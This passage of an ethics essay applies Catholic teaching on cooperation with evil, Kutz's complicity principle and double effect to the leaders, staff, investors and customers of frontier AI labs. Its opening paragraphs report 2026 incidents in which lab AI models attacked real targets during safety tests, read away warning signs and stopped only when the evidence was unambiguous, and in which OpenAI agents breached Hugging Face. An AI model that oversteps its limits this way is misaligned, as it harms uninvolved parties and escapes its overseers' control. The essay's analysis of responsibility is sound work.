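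Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a working rule for engineers reviewing an accident, and the company did not present it as an admission of moral fault. It also thought then that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Anthropic partly withdrew that judgement in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and concluding that the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them carry on. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

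The change matters for judging due care. An open internet connection is an ordinary mistake that a careful company can find and close, but a tendency to explain away warning signs is a defect in the product, and Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. In its favour, Anthropic looked for incidents that the victims had missed, stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs, and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. Still, the harm came from safety testing, which is part of how a careful lab justifies its existence.

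The courts have begun to face the same question. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the non-profit's argument that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on a California law, in force since January, which stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

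The law removes one defence, but the plaintiffs must still prove everything else. Anthropic itself warns that liability for what autonomous AI does is an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that European regulators could open investigations of both companies as early as December, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales.

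### Tolerating a lesser evil and doing one

A lab that is the principal agent has to satisfy an older and stricter rule, that no one may do evil for the sake of good. Catholic moralists drew it from Romans 3:8, where Paul complains that people slander him by saying he teaches "let us do evil that good may come". Pope Paul VI applied the rule in *Humanae Vitae* (1968) against the argument that a couple might use contraception as the lesser of two evils. Paragraph 14 allows that a person may sometimes tolerate a lesser moral evil to avoid a greater one, but it denies that even the gravest reason permits doing evil for the sake of good.

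Keenan's example of the wife who offers a belt to a husband holding a baseball bat illustrates the difference between doing a wrong and helping with it. If her offer is defensible, it is because he does the beating and she is trying to limit it. Suppose instead that she beat the children with the belt herself so that he would put down the bat. The children might suffer the same injuries, but she would be doing the lesser evil herself. When people call a safety-focused lab the lesser evil, they usually mean that a world with it in the lead is less bad than a world without it. That is an argument for tolerating the lab, but it does not yet show that the lab is entitled to do what it does.

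Pope John Paul II's *Veritatis Splendor* (1993) gives the reasoning behind the ban. In paragraphs 79 to 81, he argues that some acts are wrong because of what the person chooses to do, which theologians call the object of the act, and that good intentions or results cannot make them right. He was answering Catholic theologians known as proportionalists, who held that nobody can call a kind of act wrong without weighing its purpose and foreseeable consequences. His list of acts that are always wrong, taken from the Second Vatican Council, includes genocide, torture and slavery. Many people with no religion hold the same view about torture.

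The list does not include building dangerous machines, so whether a lab falls under the ban depends on an accurate description of what it chooses. Training a computer program is plainly not evil in itself. Killing everyone is, but no lab chooses that. The description in dispute is exposing everyone alive to some chance of death without asking them.

### Whether endangering everyone is wrong in itself

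The case that building frontier AI is itself wrong starts from rights. People have a right not to be killed, and that right would be worth little if it protected them only from certain death. Someone who plays Russian roulette with a sleeping stranger wrongs him even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Carlsmith puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and nobody has asked the rest of humanity to accept any of that risk. On this view, a lab wrongs everyone alive by imposing the risk, even if no catastrophe follows.

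Robert Nozick, whose political philosophy rests on rights of this kind, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, but small risks can't be treated the same way, because even a drive to the shops carries some chance of killing a pedestrian. Forbidding every such risk would rule out almost everything people do, so a theory of rights needs a threshold, and Nozick could not see a principled way to set one within such a theory. He also considered letting people take risks with others on condition that they compensate anyone they harm.

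This does little to defend a lab. The chance of killing somebody on a short drive is well under one in a million, and we can judge cases far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable risks even if the line is blurred. A company that killed everybody would also leave nobody to compensate. But Nozick's difficulty rules out an absolute ban on endangering people without their consent, so when endangering them is wrong, something besides the risk itself must make it wrong.

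The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes one test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that each person has a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk by others, which is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly fits, because drivers endanger one another, all gain from being able to travel, and are subject to the same speed limits. Frontier AI fits badly, because a farmer in Malawi bears the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in San Francisco but gets a much smaller share of the profits and has no say in how fast the companies go. She may well benefit from better medicines, but Hansson's test also requires the arrangement to be fair to her, and the companies have mostly set its terms themselves.

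Defenders of building reply that people already face a risk of catastrophe and that the lab lowers it. On the made-up figures used earlier, the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent without the lab and 18 per cent with it. The people who bear the risk the lab adds also benefit from the larger reduction in existing risk, so nobody is sacrificed for anyone else, as a patient would be if a surgeon killed him to save five others. Anyone choosing purely for her own sake would take the 18 per cent, so it is hard to see how the lab has wronged her.

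This is a much better argument than simply appealing to the greater good. Its weakness is that it treats all the risk as one quantity. A man who takes the car keys from a drunk friend makes the road safer, but he is still at fault if he speeds on the way home. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) helps explain why. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. He thinks such principles can allow some risks, since avoiding every risk would restrict life intolerably, but must require reasonable precautions. Somebody harmed by a lab's own system could therefore complain that the lab did not take the care it owed. Showing that its research had made other companies' systems safer would not answer that complaint.

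The "background" is also made up of companies much like the lab. If five developers each take the other four's work as given, each can excuse its own contribution, even though together they create a danger that none of them could justify. This objection is weaker if, as Karnofsky thinks, most of the others would continue whatever the lab did.

Consent raises a further problem. A surgeon may perform an operation that might kill an unconscious patient if he will die without it, but she may not operate on a patient who is awake and has not agreed, however good the odds. Defenders of building can compare humanity to the unconscious patient, since nobody can ask eight billion people in time. But governments can forbid development or set conditions on people's behalf, so the comparison holds only while governments cannot act. A lab that relies on it has a strong reason to help them act, and a very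 poor excuse if it obstructs them. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier development, which is at least consistent with helping governments act.

Aquinas thinks a starving man who takes bread without permission is not stealing, but only if his need is urgent and obvious and he has no other remedy. By the same reasoning, endangering people without their permission may not always wrong them. A lab may not meet these conditions, however, because experts dispute the emergency it cites, and legislation is another remedy, though a slow one.

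On balance, building frontier AI does not seem evil in itself in the way that torture is, because more care and a fairer say for those at risk could make it acceptable, while no amount of care could make torture acceptable. A lab may still be doing wrong now because it falls short on care or fairness, and the 2026 incidents are evidence that the whole industry has fallen short on care. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is large, and that no lab can yet control what it is building, has good reason to conclude that no lab can take due care at present. In practice, that conclusion amounts to an absolute ban until the science improves.

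### Three relationships that need separate answers

Much of the confusion over defensive building comes from giving one answer to three different questions. If a lab's own system causes a catastrophe, the lab is a principal agent in it, for the reasons already given.

When someone misuses a lab's model, the misuser commits the wrong and the lab has supplied the means. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers of civilian AI are responsible for uses in war that they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they never intended them. They distinguish these developers from hammer manufacturers, whom nobody holds responsible for murders, because AI can add to the power of almost every other technology and everyone in the business already knows that armed groups will use it. Developers can reduce their responsibility by taking steps such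 as testing thoroughly, marking models so that others can trace them, and monitoring for conflict-related uses.

A model that a lab runs on its own computers also differs from the hammer because the lab handles every request and can refuse one. Farrell describes someone who lights a candle to read by and then sees a stranger take it to light a stick of dynamite. Lighting the candle was innocent, but its owner now has a duty to stop the stranger. A lab that watches how people use its model has the same duty whenever it sees an attack beginning. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download no longer controls how people use it, so it has to consider most of the risks before release.

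The case is harder when a rival does the wrong. If another company shortens its safety tests because the careful lab is catching up, that company is in the wrong, but the lab has given it a motive. Barrera would hold the lab responsible simply for taking part. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that everyone who joined in the bombing of Dresden in 1945 is accountable for it, whether or not their own part made a difference, and Barrera extends this idea to markets, where nobody coordinates the harm. Farrell objects that this would make honest and dishonest traders equally responsible for the market's effects. He would hold people to account only for harms they can foresee and avoid.

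That rule is lenient towards a shopper, who cannot trace the origin of everything she buys, but much harsher on a lab. Frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, and a safety-focused lab justifies its existence with a forecast of their behaviour. It therefore cannot claim that it could not foresee how they would react to a new competitor.

The remaining relationship is between the lab and its employees, investors, chip suppliers and customers. If the lab does wrong, most of them are cooperators in the proper sense. But a chief executive or research director who helps decide what the company will train is one of the wrongdoers, even if formally an employee.

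### Aquinas's nine ways of sharing in an injustice

A list in Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 62, article 7) helps to place these people. He asks who besides the thief must repay the victim of a theft, and gives nine ways of sharing the responsibility. Medieval students learned the list as a line of Latin verse, and Farrell notes that Albert the Great, Aquinas's teacher, used the same one. Flannery prefers this starting point to the later focus on the helper and the wrongdoer because it keeps the injured person in view and is easier to apply to institutions.

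The table supposes, for the sake of argument, that a lab is doing wrong by building.

| Way of sharing | When it creates a debt to the victim, for Aquinas | Who fits it around a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Always, and before anyone else's | Executives and directors who decide to train the system |
| Advising | When the advice probably led to the wrong | Consultants who recommend going faster |
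| Consenting | When the wrong needed that consent | Shareholders or trustees with the power to block |
| Flattering | When the flattery probably led to the wrong | Admirers who persuade staff that only they can be trusted |
| Sheltering | When someone harbours and supports the wrongdoer | Officials who shield the lab from liability |
| Taking part | When someone joins in the act and its proceeds | Researchers, engineers and early investors |
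| Keeping silent | When someone's office requires them to speak | Safety staff who hide what they find |
| Not preventing | When someone's office requires them to prevent it | Regulators and governments |
| Not denouncing | When someone's office requires them to report it | Auditors and official testers |

Anthropic's founders can outvote its other shareholders, so they can be responsible for what they consent to as well as what they order. An ordinary investor who bought a few shares after the company went public cannot block anything, and his money went to another investor, not to the lab. But he shares in the proceeds and stands to gain if the lab goes faster. An early backer whose money paid for the first models is much closer to taking part in what the lab does.

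Chip suppliers and cloud companies are harder to classify. Aquinas has in mind somebody who joins the theft and takes some of the loot, and a chipmaker is more like the merchant who sells the thieves a ladder. A chipmaker can argue in its defense that its chips have many uses. That defense weakens if it designs equipment for one lab's training runs, or invests in the lab and so takes a share of the gains.

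Customers are hard to place on the list. Someone who pays for a subscription did not help to build the model she is using, though her money helps to pay for the next one. Farrell argues that consumers cannot be expected to investigate everything they buy, and should be selective based on which causes matter most to them and what alternatives they have. This seems right for a student who uses Claude for her essays, but much less convincing for a large company or government department whose contract pays for a noticeable part of a training run.

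The last three ways cover people who may think they are not involved at all. Aquinas says that officials owe repayment if thieves prosper through their neglect, because the public pays them to keep justice. A regulator who knows of a danger and does nothing therefore bears more responsibility than a passer-by who knows just as much. Similarly, an employee whose job is to test a model has a special duty to report that it is dangerous, but a cook in the company canteen does not.

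Aquinas is asking about repayment, so his list works well for the hacked companies, which can seek repayment first from the lab that ordered the test and then from the firm that ran it. The list works badly for extinction, which would leave nobody to make or receive repayment. To meet their duties, people in the same roles have to prevent extinction.

### Where the examination stops, and for whom

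If building frontier AI is wrong in itself, the lab's leaders cannot justify it by appealing to careless rivals or valuable research, just as the bribed official cannot appeal to his greedier colleague. The same is true of everyone whose share in the decisions makes them a coordinate agent. Others, such as an engineer, a chip salesman or a canteen cook, are helping with a wrong that is not their own. They would each still have to ask whether their help is formal or material, and whether they have enough reason to give it.

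If building is wrong only when a lab lacks due care or imposes the risk unfairly, the lab has more to justify. It must justify the deaths its own systems might cause as a side effect of its work, and it is responsible as a cooperator for what it helps misusers and rivals do. Its staff may then take their jobs with a clear conscience, but an engineer who cuts short a safety test to meet a launch date would herself be doing wrong.

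## Judging intention and closeness: formal and material cooperation

If a lab is doing wrong, no reason can excuse an engineer or a cook whose help is formal, not even the hope of saving lives by staying. If their help is only material, they may have a good enough reason to stay. The line between the two therefore matters a great deal, and theologians have argued about where to draw it since Rome condemned the excuse of the servant who helped his master climb through a window.

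### The servant's excuse

Number 51 among the claims that Pope Innocent XI condemned in 1679 concerns a servant who lends his shoulders so that his master can climb in to rape a young woman, and who often helps in other ways, such as carrying a ladder or opening a gate. The claim, in Flannery's translation, was that the servant does not sin mortally if he acts out of fear that his master might treat him badly, throw him out of the house or give him angry looks.

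The condemnation has two possible explanations. The servant's reason may have been too weak, since angry looks, or even the loss of a home, are far less serious than a rape. In that case, a threat to his life might have excused him. Or lifting a man through that window may be a kind of help that no threat can excuse. Flannery prefers the second explanation, noting that the servant need not want the rape, yet Innocent held that he sinned mortally. This does not settle the question, because someone can also sin gravely by giving material help without a good enough reason.

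Liguori, writing in the following century, held that contributing to the other person's bad will is always a sin. He allowed material cooperation, which contributes only to the bad action, if the helper's act is good or morally neutral in itself and the helper has a just reason. That reason must be proportionate to both the gravity of the other person's sin and how closely the help contributes to it. A clerk who forges a document for a thief fails the first condition, because forgery is itself wrong.

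Liguori's rulings on particular servants are harder to follow. He held that a servant may never carry love letters to his master's mistress, even in grave fear, because this feeds the master's lust. For the same reason, he rejected some authors' view that a servant may take a prostitute food or other small presents from his master. Yet he thought holding a ladder for a thief, or opening a strongbox for him, was neutral and might be permissible. Flannery sees no great difference between delivering a present and holding a ladder. In *Cooperation with Evil* (2019), he agrees with most of Liguori's verdicts but finds the philosophy behind them often lacks coherence.

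### What it takes to share a wrongdoer's will

On the most common reading of Liguori, help is formal when the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Moral Reflections On Vaccines Prepared From Cells Derived From Aborted Human Foetuses* (2005), a study by the Vatican's advisers on medical ethics, defines it this way. This reading is simple but lenient toward reluctant helpers. A man who dislikes the crime and wants only his pay seems to give only material help, however much of the work he does.

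Curran went further in his 1974 article. He argued that if the supposed wrongdoer acts in good conscience, there is no bad will to share, and so no formal cooperation. A doctor who thinks sterilisation wrong could therefore sterilise a patient who thinks it right. Staff at a safety-focused lab could use this argument, since its leaders say they are doing good and may well believe it. The American theologian Germain Grisez rejects the argument in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* (1997). He argues that a doctor who accepts $300 to perform an abortion intends the abortion, even if he believes it is right, and that another person can share that intention. On this view, the sincerity of a lab's leaders might lessen their guilt, but staff who shared their intention would still be cooperating formally.

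Flannery thinks the common reading also misstates Liguori, who wrote of *contributing* to a bad will, not of sharing an intention. Flannery argues that a person's will covers more than the aim they have in mind. His example is a medical student who opposes abortion but will fail his internship unless he assists at one. The abortionist's intention governs everything in the room, including how the patient lies and the order of the instruments on the tray. By handing over the instruments, the student becomes involved in what the abortionist's will has arranged, so he cooperates formally even though he hates the result. The receptionist who has never thought about abortion does not become involved in this sense, because keeping visitors out of an operating room makes sense whatever is happening inside. But a fellow receptionist who supports abortion becomes involved through his own intention,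 even if he behaves identically at the desk.

Grisez looks at what the helper's own choice includes, and counts help as formal if the helper shares any bad intention with the wrongdoer, whether as a means or as an end. In one of his cases, a gang boss called Angela wants to burn a rival's warehouse out of revenge. Tony, who works for the rival, tells her when flammable goods will arrive, because he enjoys watching large fires. His help is formal because he and Angela both intend the fire, though for different reasons.

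Feeling disgust at a wrong does not rule out formal cooperation in it either. Christine manages an agency for temporary workers, and a client will sign a contract only if she arranges for an escort service to supply prostitutes and passes the bills through her books. She finds prostitution repugnant, but she makes the arrangement so that the client will get what it wants, so she intends the prostitution as her means to the contract. Grisez contrasts such cases with Jane, a police officer who opposes abortion but obeys an order to keep campaigners away from women approaching a clinic because she fears for her job. Jane's help is material, but her colleague George, who has invested in the clinic, does the same work so that it will make more money, and his help is formal. A short way to apply Grisez's test is to ask whether the helper does anything *in order that* the wrong should happen.

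| Helper | Shared-intention reading | Flannery | Grisez |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servant who lifts his master out of fear | Material | Formal | Probably material, but without reason enough |
| Medical student who opposes the abortion | Material | Formal | Material, though it may still be wrong |
| Receptionist who has never thought about it | Material | Material | Material |
| Receptionist who turns visitors away for the cause | Formal | Formal | Formal |

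Flannery's reading explains the condemnation of 1679 without guesswork about how frightened the servant was. But it has trouble with a bank clerk who fills a robber's sack at gunpoint. Filling the sack makes sense only as part of the robbery, so she has entered the robber's scene, yet hardly anyone would say that she had joined in his wrong. Flannery could answer that the bank would rather lose the money than have the clerk killed, so she wrongs nobody by handing it over, whereas the young woman in the house would never agree to the servant saving himself at her expense. Grisez's answer is simpler, since on his account the clerk chooses to do what the robber demands so that he will not shoot her, and she does not intend the theft.

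The medical student could say much the same. Grisez would not necessarily excuse him, because Grisez thinks material cooperation can be seriously wrong and complains that even many moral advisers worry only about formal cooperation. Grisez and Flannery might both tell the student to refuse, but they differ over whether a strong enough reason could ever allow him to agree. Anyone who hopes to justify working at a lab by the good they can do there has to settle that question first.

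In 1994 the American bishops tried to deal with reluctant helpers through the idea of implicit formal cooperation. Someone who denies sharing the wrongdoer's aim may still cooperate formally if nothing else can distinguish the two aims. Grisez objects that this judges people from the outside. Depending on what the bishops meant by an aim, a secretary who types her employer's dishonest letters would be a party to the lying, and Jesus, by carrying his cross, would have cooperated formally in the wrong done to him. *Avoiding Cooperation with Evil*, an article in the priests' magazine *Homiletic & Pastoral Review*, is closer to the bishops' view. It classes an anaesthetist who assists at sterilisations as probably a formal cooperator, whatever she says about her intentions.

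The same article includes a security guard, Robert, who has no strong view about abortion but likes working at an abortion clinic for the bonus. The argument is that he must want the clinic to stay in business, so he implicitly intends the abortions. By that reasoning, anyone whose pay depends on a lab's success formally cooperates in whatever the lab does. But an undertaker's living depends on people dying, and he doesn't intend their deaths, because he does nothing to bring them about. Robert profits from the abortions and helps the clinic run, which may be wrong, but his bonus alone doesn't show that he guards the door so that women will have abortions.

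### How close the help comes

Material help requires a proportionate reason, and the manuals measured the help largely by its closeness to the wrongdoing. Homiletic & Pastoral Review illustrates the scale with three employees of an imaginary hospital, none of whom approves of sterilisation. Anna hands the surgeon instruments during sterilisations, which is immediate cooperation. Jessica cleans the operating theatre after every kind of surgery, so her help is mediate but still proximate. Alan helps run the computer system for patient records, which is mediate and remote cooperation. Anna needs the strongest reason to stay in her job and Alan needs the weakest.

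The manual writers never agreed on exactly where proximate cooperation ends and remote cooperation begins. Some thought immediate cooperation was always formal. Many others allowed it only if what was lost was something like money, not life or health, which is how they excused the bank clerk.

Grisez denies that closeness matters in itself. He thinks it usually goes along with things that do matter, such as the chance that the work will corrupt the helper or encourage the wrongdoer. One of his examples is Pedro, who buys vegetables for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their migrant workers. Pedro is far from the fields, but his orders keep the growers in business, and the longer he does the job, the less the injustice troubles him. If some of the workers are his relatives, he may have to give up the job for the sake of the family, even if he could otherwise justify keeping it.

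Another of Grisez's characters, a secretary called Helen, types letters that she knows contain some lies. That may be permissible. But she is good at her job and wants to advance, so she suggests a change that makes a letter more convincing, and she then begins to cooperate formally. Her employer may go on to ask her to draft the letters herself. After several pay rises, she may also learn that the firm belongs to a criminal syndicate, and her original reason for staying may no longer be good enough. People who join a lab to make it safer can follow a similar course without ever making a decision that looks important.

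People can also cooperate in a wrong by failing to act. The Pontifical Academy for Life defines passive cooperation as not denouncing or obstructing a wrong when one had a duty to do so, as in the last three items on Aquinas's list. A nurse who sees a doctor remove a feeding tube in order to kill a patient cooperates if she says nothing, because the patient is in her care. The Academy thinks people should generally avoid passive material cooperation but need not do so if the burden on them would be very great.

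Help also varies in how much the wrongdoer needs it. Many of the manuals called help necessary if the wrongdoer could not go ahead without it, and Grisez agrees that a helper has a stronger reason to refuse when refusing would prevent the wrong. Homiletic & Pastoral Review warns that this does not justify helping whenever someone else would do so. Jessica cannot justify cleaning the theatre by saying that the surgeon would easily find another cleaner, although this is the most common excuse for wrongful cooperation in medicine, according to the Catholic ethicist Luke Gormally. The two points are consistent because a helper who could be replaced has one less reason to refuse but still needs a reason to help.

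### Vaccines grown in cells from aborted foetuses

In 2003 Debra Vinnedge, who ran an American group called Children of God for Life, asked the Vatican whether Catholic parents could give their children vaccines grown in cells descended from aborted foetuses, and whether they could refuse them. The cells came from abortions performed decades earlier for reasons unrelated to the vaccines. For readers who see nothing wrong in abortion, a medicine that owes something to experiments on prisoners raises a similar question.

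The most important of these vaccines protects against rubella, a mild illness in children that can kill or disable a foetus if a pregnant woman catches it. In its 2005 answer, the Pontifical Academy for Life cited a 1964 American epidemic that led to 2,100 newborn deaths and 11,250 miscarriages and abortions. Parents who refused the vaccine to protest against abortion could therefore put other people's unborn children at risk.

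The Academy judged the people involved separately. It held that making and selling such vaccines was wrong in principle because it could encourage further abortions for the same purpose, though responsibility varied along the chain of production. It considered parents and doctors who used the vaccines very remote from the original abortions. They had a duty to choose an alternative if there was one and to press for one if there wasn't, but could use the existing vaccine for the time being if the danger to health was considerable. The Academy thought the parents' consciences were under a kind of coercion, and that children should not have to bear the burden of a campaign against the drug companies.

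Some ethics committees had proposed a criterion of independence for scientists who used such cells in research, under which they could use the material as long as they were clearly separate from the people who had destroyed the embryos. In *Dignitas Personae* (2008), the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the Vatican's doctrinal office, rejected this criterion as insufficient. It argued that a scientist contradicts himself if he says he disapproves of an injustice but accepts its products for his own work. Researchers must therefore refuse such material even if they have no close connection with those who performed the abortion. The Congregation still allowed that grave reasons could justify using it, and gave parents worried about their children's health as an example. It added that in organisations that use these cells, those who decide to use them bear a different responsibility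 from those with no voice in the decision.

The same question arose for far more people during the Covid-19 pandemic. In its *Note on the morality of using some anti-Covid-19 vaccines* (2020), the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith described the cooperation of people who accept the vaccine as material, passive and remote. It said they had no obligation to avoid this cooperation when the danger was as serious as an otherwise uncontainable epidemic. But accepting the vaccine should not be taken as approval of abortion, and the Congregation urged companies and governments to provide vaccines that did not raise this problem. It also held that vaccination should be voluntary, and that people who refused for reasons of conscience must do their utmost to avoid infecting others.

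The Vatican was stricter with researchers than with parents, and distance from the abortion cannot explain why. A scientist who orders a cell line from a catalogue is about as far from the abortion as the parent of a child who receives the vaccine. But the scientist could usually choose other materials, while the parent takes what the doctor has, and the child may fall ill without the vaccine. The scientist's orders are also part of his regular work, so they help make using such material normal. These differences support Grisez's view that closeness matters mainly because of what tends to go with it.

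Flannery doubts that the Covid vaccines involve cooperation with abortion. Pfizer and Moderna tested theirs on a cell line derived from a foetus aborted in the 1970s, but neither company had any connection with whoever performed the abortion or created the cell line. He argues that cooperation requires somebody to cooperate with, so the reasons for avoiding these vaccines must be different, such as respect for the dead. He has a point, since nobody can now contribute to an abortion from fifty years ago. The Vatican's reasoning works better as a warning about what using such cells might encourage in future. Flannery's defence is weaker for an AI lab's customers, because their payments go towards the next model.

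### Kutz and accountability without making a difference

The philosopher Christopher Kutz bases accountability on participation. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) sets out Kutz's Complicity Principle, which holds that people who intentionally join in a wrong must answer for what the others do as well as for their own share, even if their own share changed nothing. Joining in means intending to do one's part in something a group is doing together. A participant need not want the result for its own sake or know everyone else involved.

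The bombing of Dresden shows why Kutz thinks the principle is necessary. About 1,000 aircraft with 8,000 crewmen started the firestorm, which probably killed 35,000 civilians in one night. Levine writes in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that 999 aircraft would have killed just as many, so every airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference. If accountability required making a difference, none of them would be accountable for any of the deaths. Levine doesn't think the airmen individually committed homicide, but he thinks they owe something that a person at home in Iowa does not, such as regret, honesty about what they did, and perhaps support for peace with Germany afterwards.

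*Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) applies the idea to the American government lawyers whose memoranda after 2001 argued that interrogators could lawfully use methods that international law forbids. The lawyers facilitated the policy but did not make it. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused to sign, and that some interrogations may have taken place before they wrote the memoranda. He argues that they could still be accomplices, just as someone who lends a burglar a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the burglar's own tools never break. In Kutz's view, the law requires only the possibility that the help will matter. Gardner disagrees, because he thinks that accomplices always make a difference.

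Kutz's principle covers more than formal cooperation. Farrell imagines a car company whose executive orders staff to fit devices that cheat emissions tests, partly for profit and partly because he enjoys breaking the law. The subordinate who has the devices fitted acts only because she fears for her career, but she chooses the cheating itself, so Farrell counts her help as formal. The sales staff merely sell the cars, and he counts their help as material. Under Kutz's principle, staff who know about the devices and sell the cars as their part of the company's plan may be accountable for the cheating too. Lawson would go further and blame anyone who knowingly participates in a collective harm, whether or not they see themselves as part of a team.

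Farrell objects that such principles leave no room for people who help with a wrong without being responsible for it. The objection is fair if being accountable means being guilty, but it is much weaker if accountability means what Levine describes, because a person may have good reason to take part in something and still owe an explanation to those it harmed. Kutz's principle is more useful for identifying who must answer for a wrong than for deciding whether any of them should resign.

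### Six people around a lab

Suppose that a lab does wrong by the very act of building frontier AI, because this puts everyone alive at risk. The lab's leaders intend to train a more powerful system, and anyone who acts so that they will succeed shares that intention. That person's cooperation is formal, even though nobody at the lab wants a catastrophe. Under Grisez's test, a better motive would not change this, just as it did not matter that Tony wanted no revenge.

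Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and the pretraining lead's job is to make it succeed. If she also helps to decide whether the lab trains the model, she is one of the principal agents. If she only carries out the decision, her help is immediate and, on any of the three readings, formal, because she is trying to achieve a successful training run. If she works there reluctantly, believing that a worse company would otherwise lead, she is like Christine, who would also have preferred a different way of reaching her goal. Most of the engineers under her are in the same position. Grisez says that hospital managers cannot undertake to have sterilisations done properly without intending the sterilisations to work, and likewise an engineer whose task is to keep the run from failing must intend the run to succeed. A technician who maintains the network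 for the whole company is more like Jessica the cleaner.

**The alignment researcher.** How close an alignment researcher is to the wrong depends on which kind of alignment work she does. If she studies finished models and publishes their flaws, her work would make sense even if the lab never trained another, so she stays outside the scene in Flannery's sense. Her help is material and fairly remote, and it may even hinder the building. If she develops the training methods that turn a raw model into a product, she is taking part in making it, which Flannery would call formal cooperation. Grisez would ask whether she does it so that the lab can go on to the next model or only so that this one does less harm, and she may find it difficult to answer honestly. Helen's career is a warning that a researcher can move from the first kind of work to the second, one request at a time.

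Her reason for joining matters just as much. If she came because she wants a careful lab to win the race, she intends the lab to build as her means to a safer world. Her cooperation is then formal if building is wrong, while the cook who thinks only of his wages cooperates materially. This follows from what she believes, though it seems unfair that the person with the nobler motive should be judged more harshly, and a critic of the absolute ban on formal cooperation could fairly use this against it. Someone who supports defensive building cannot excuse herself by saying that she merely tolerates it, so she has to show that it isn't wrong.

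**The policy employee** explains the company's views to legislators and drafts its proposals. If she campaigns for safety rules that would bind every lab, her work makes sense whether or not her own employer builds anything. Her help with the building is then material and remote, and she may do more to restrain it than to assist it. But if her task is to remove a rule that blocks the next training run, her aim is to let the run go ahead, and her help is formal. She then resembles Kutz's government lawyers, and she can't defend herself by saying that the lab would probably have trained the model anyway.

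An outside evaluator works for a separate organisation that tests the lab's models for dangerous abilities. Like a surveyor inspecting a building, he does worthwhile work whoever the owner is, so his cooperation is normally material. If the lab will not release a model without his report, his cooperation is more proximate, but he also has more power to prevent harm. Under Kutz's principle, he doesn't participate in building the model unless he has come to share the goal of launching it. Levine raises a similar question about a reporter travelling with an army unit that kills a civilian, but does not answer it. The evaluator's greatest risk is cooperating passively by withholding a finding that it was his job to report.

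**The investor.** An early backer who funds a training run wants it to succeed because her profit depends on it, so her cooperation is formal even if the technology frightens her. Someone who later buys a few shares from another investor gives the lab little or no help. He profits from the lab's work without bringing it about, much as Robert the guard profits from the clinic. He comes closer to formal cooperation if he uses his votes to make the lab go faster. Kutz's approach is harsher. In Levine's account of it, a person who buys shares in a company whose negligence kills people has to answer for that even if she had no reason to know of it. A worker whose pension fund bought the shares did not choose them, so the Vatican's allowance for people with no voice in a decision applies to him.

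A student who pays for a chatbot to help with her work contributes one small payment among millions. Her cooperation is material, mediate and remote, so a modest reason is enough to justify it. The comparison with vaccines only partly favours her, because she is much less in need than the parent of a child at risk, and a free model or another tool may serve her as well. Lawson's wider principle might hold her accountable if she knows where her money goes, but Kutz's would not, since she is not trying to do her part in building anything. But if she subscribes because she wants the careful lab to beat its rivals, she is in the same moral position as an alignment researcher with the same hope, though she contributes far less.

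These judgements change if building is wrong only when a lab takes too little care, the view that seemed more plausible earlier. Wanting the model to exist is then innocent, and formal cooperation means sharing in the decision to go ahead without proper care. An evaluator who agreed to tone down his report so that the launch could proceed, or an investor who pushed for an earlier release knowing that the tests were unfinished, would be cooperating formally. People with no part in such decisions would be giving material help to a dangerous project and would have to ask whether the good they hoped for was proportionate to the danger.

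## Applying double effect to building a dangerous system

The rules on cooperation cannot excuse a lab's leaders for what their own system does. Double effect might excuse them if a catastrophe would be a side effect of their work, but it requires more than a proportionate reason.

### From self-defence to a general rule

In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 64, article 7), Aquinas permits striking an attacker on the grounds that one act can have two effects and takes its moral character from the one the agent intends. He adds that only someone acting with public authority, such as a soldier, may intend to kill, and then only for the common good.

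Theologians have long argued about what Aquinas meant by "intend". Leonard Lessius and several others thought a defender could choose the attacker's death as a means of defence. The Jesuit Vicente Alonso revived this reading in 1937, arguing that Aquinas ruled out killing only as an end in itself. Mangan replies in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* that Aquinas lets the soldier intend to kill *for the sake of* the common good. That is killing as a means, so "intend" must cover means as well as ends. If Alonso were right, a lab could find in Aquinas at least one case where deliberate harm is allowed as a means to something good, but Mangan's reading gives it no such precedent.

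By about 1600 moralists were using this reasoning for other cases, including civilian deaths in war and help with another person's sin. They still treated each kind of case separately. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, a Carmelite from Salamanca, turned the reasoning into something close to a general rule, although his stated subject was unwanted sexual pleasure. The Jesuit Jean-Pierre Gury gave the rule its modern form in a textbook that first appeared in 1850. A person may do something that has a good and a bad effect if:

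1. the act is good in itself, or at least neutral;
2. the person intends only the good effect;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

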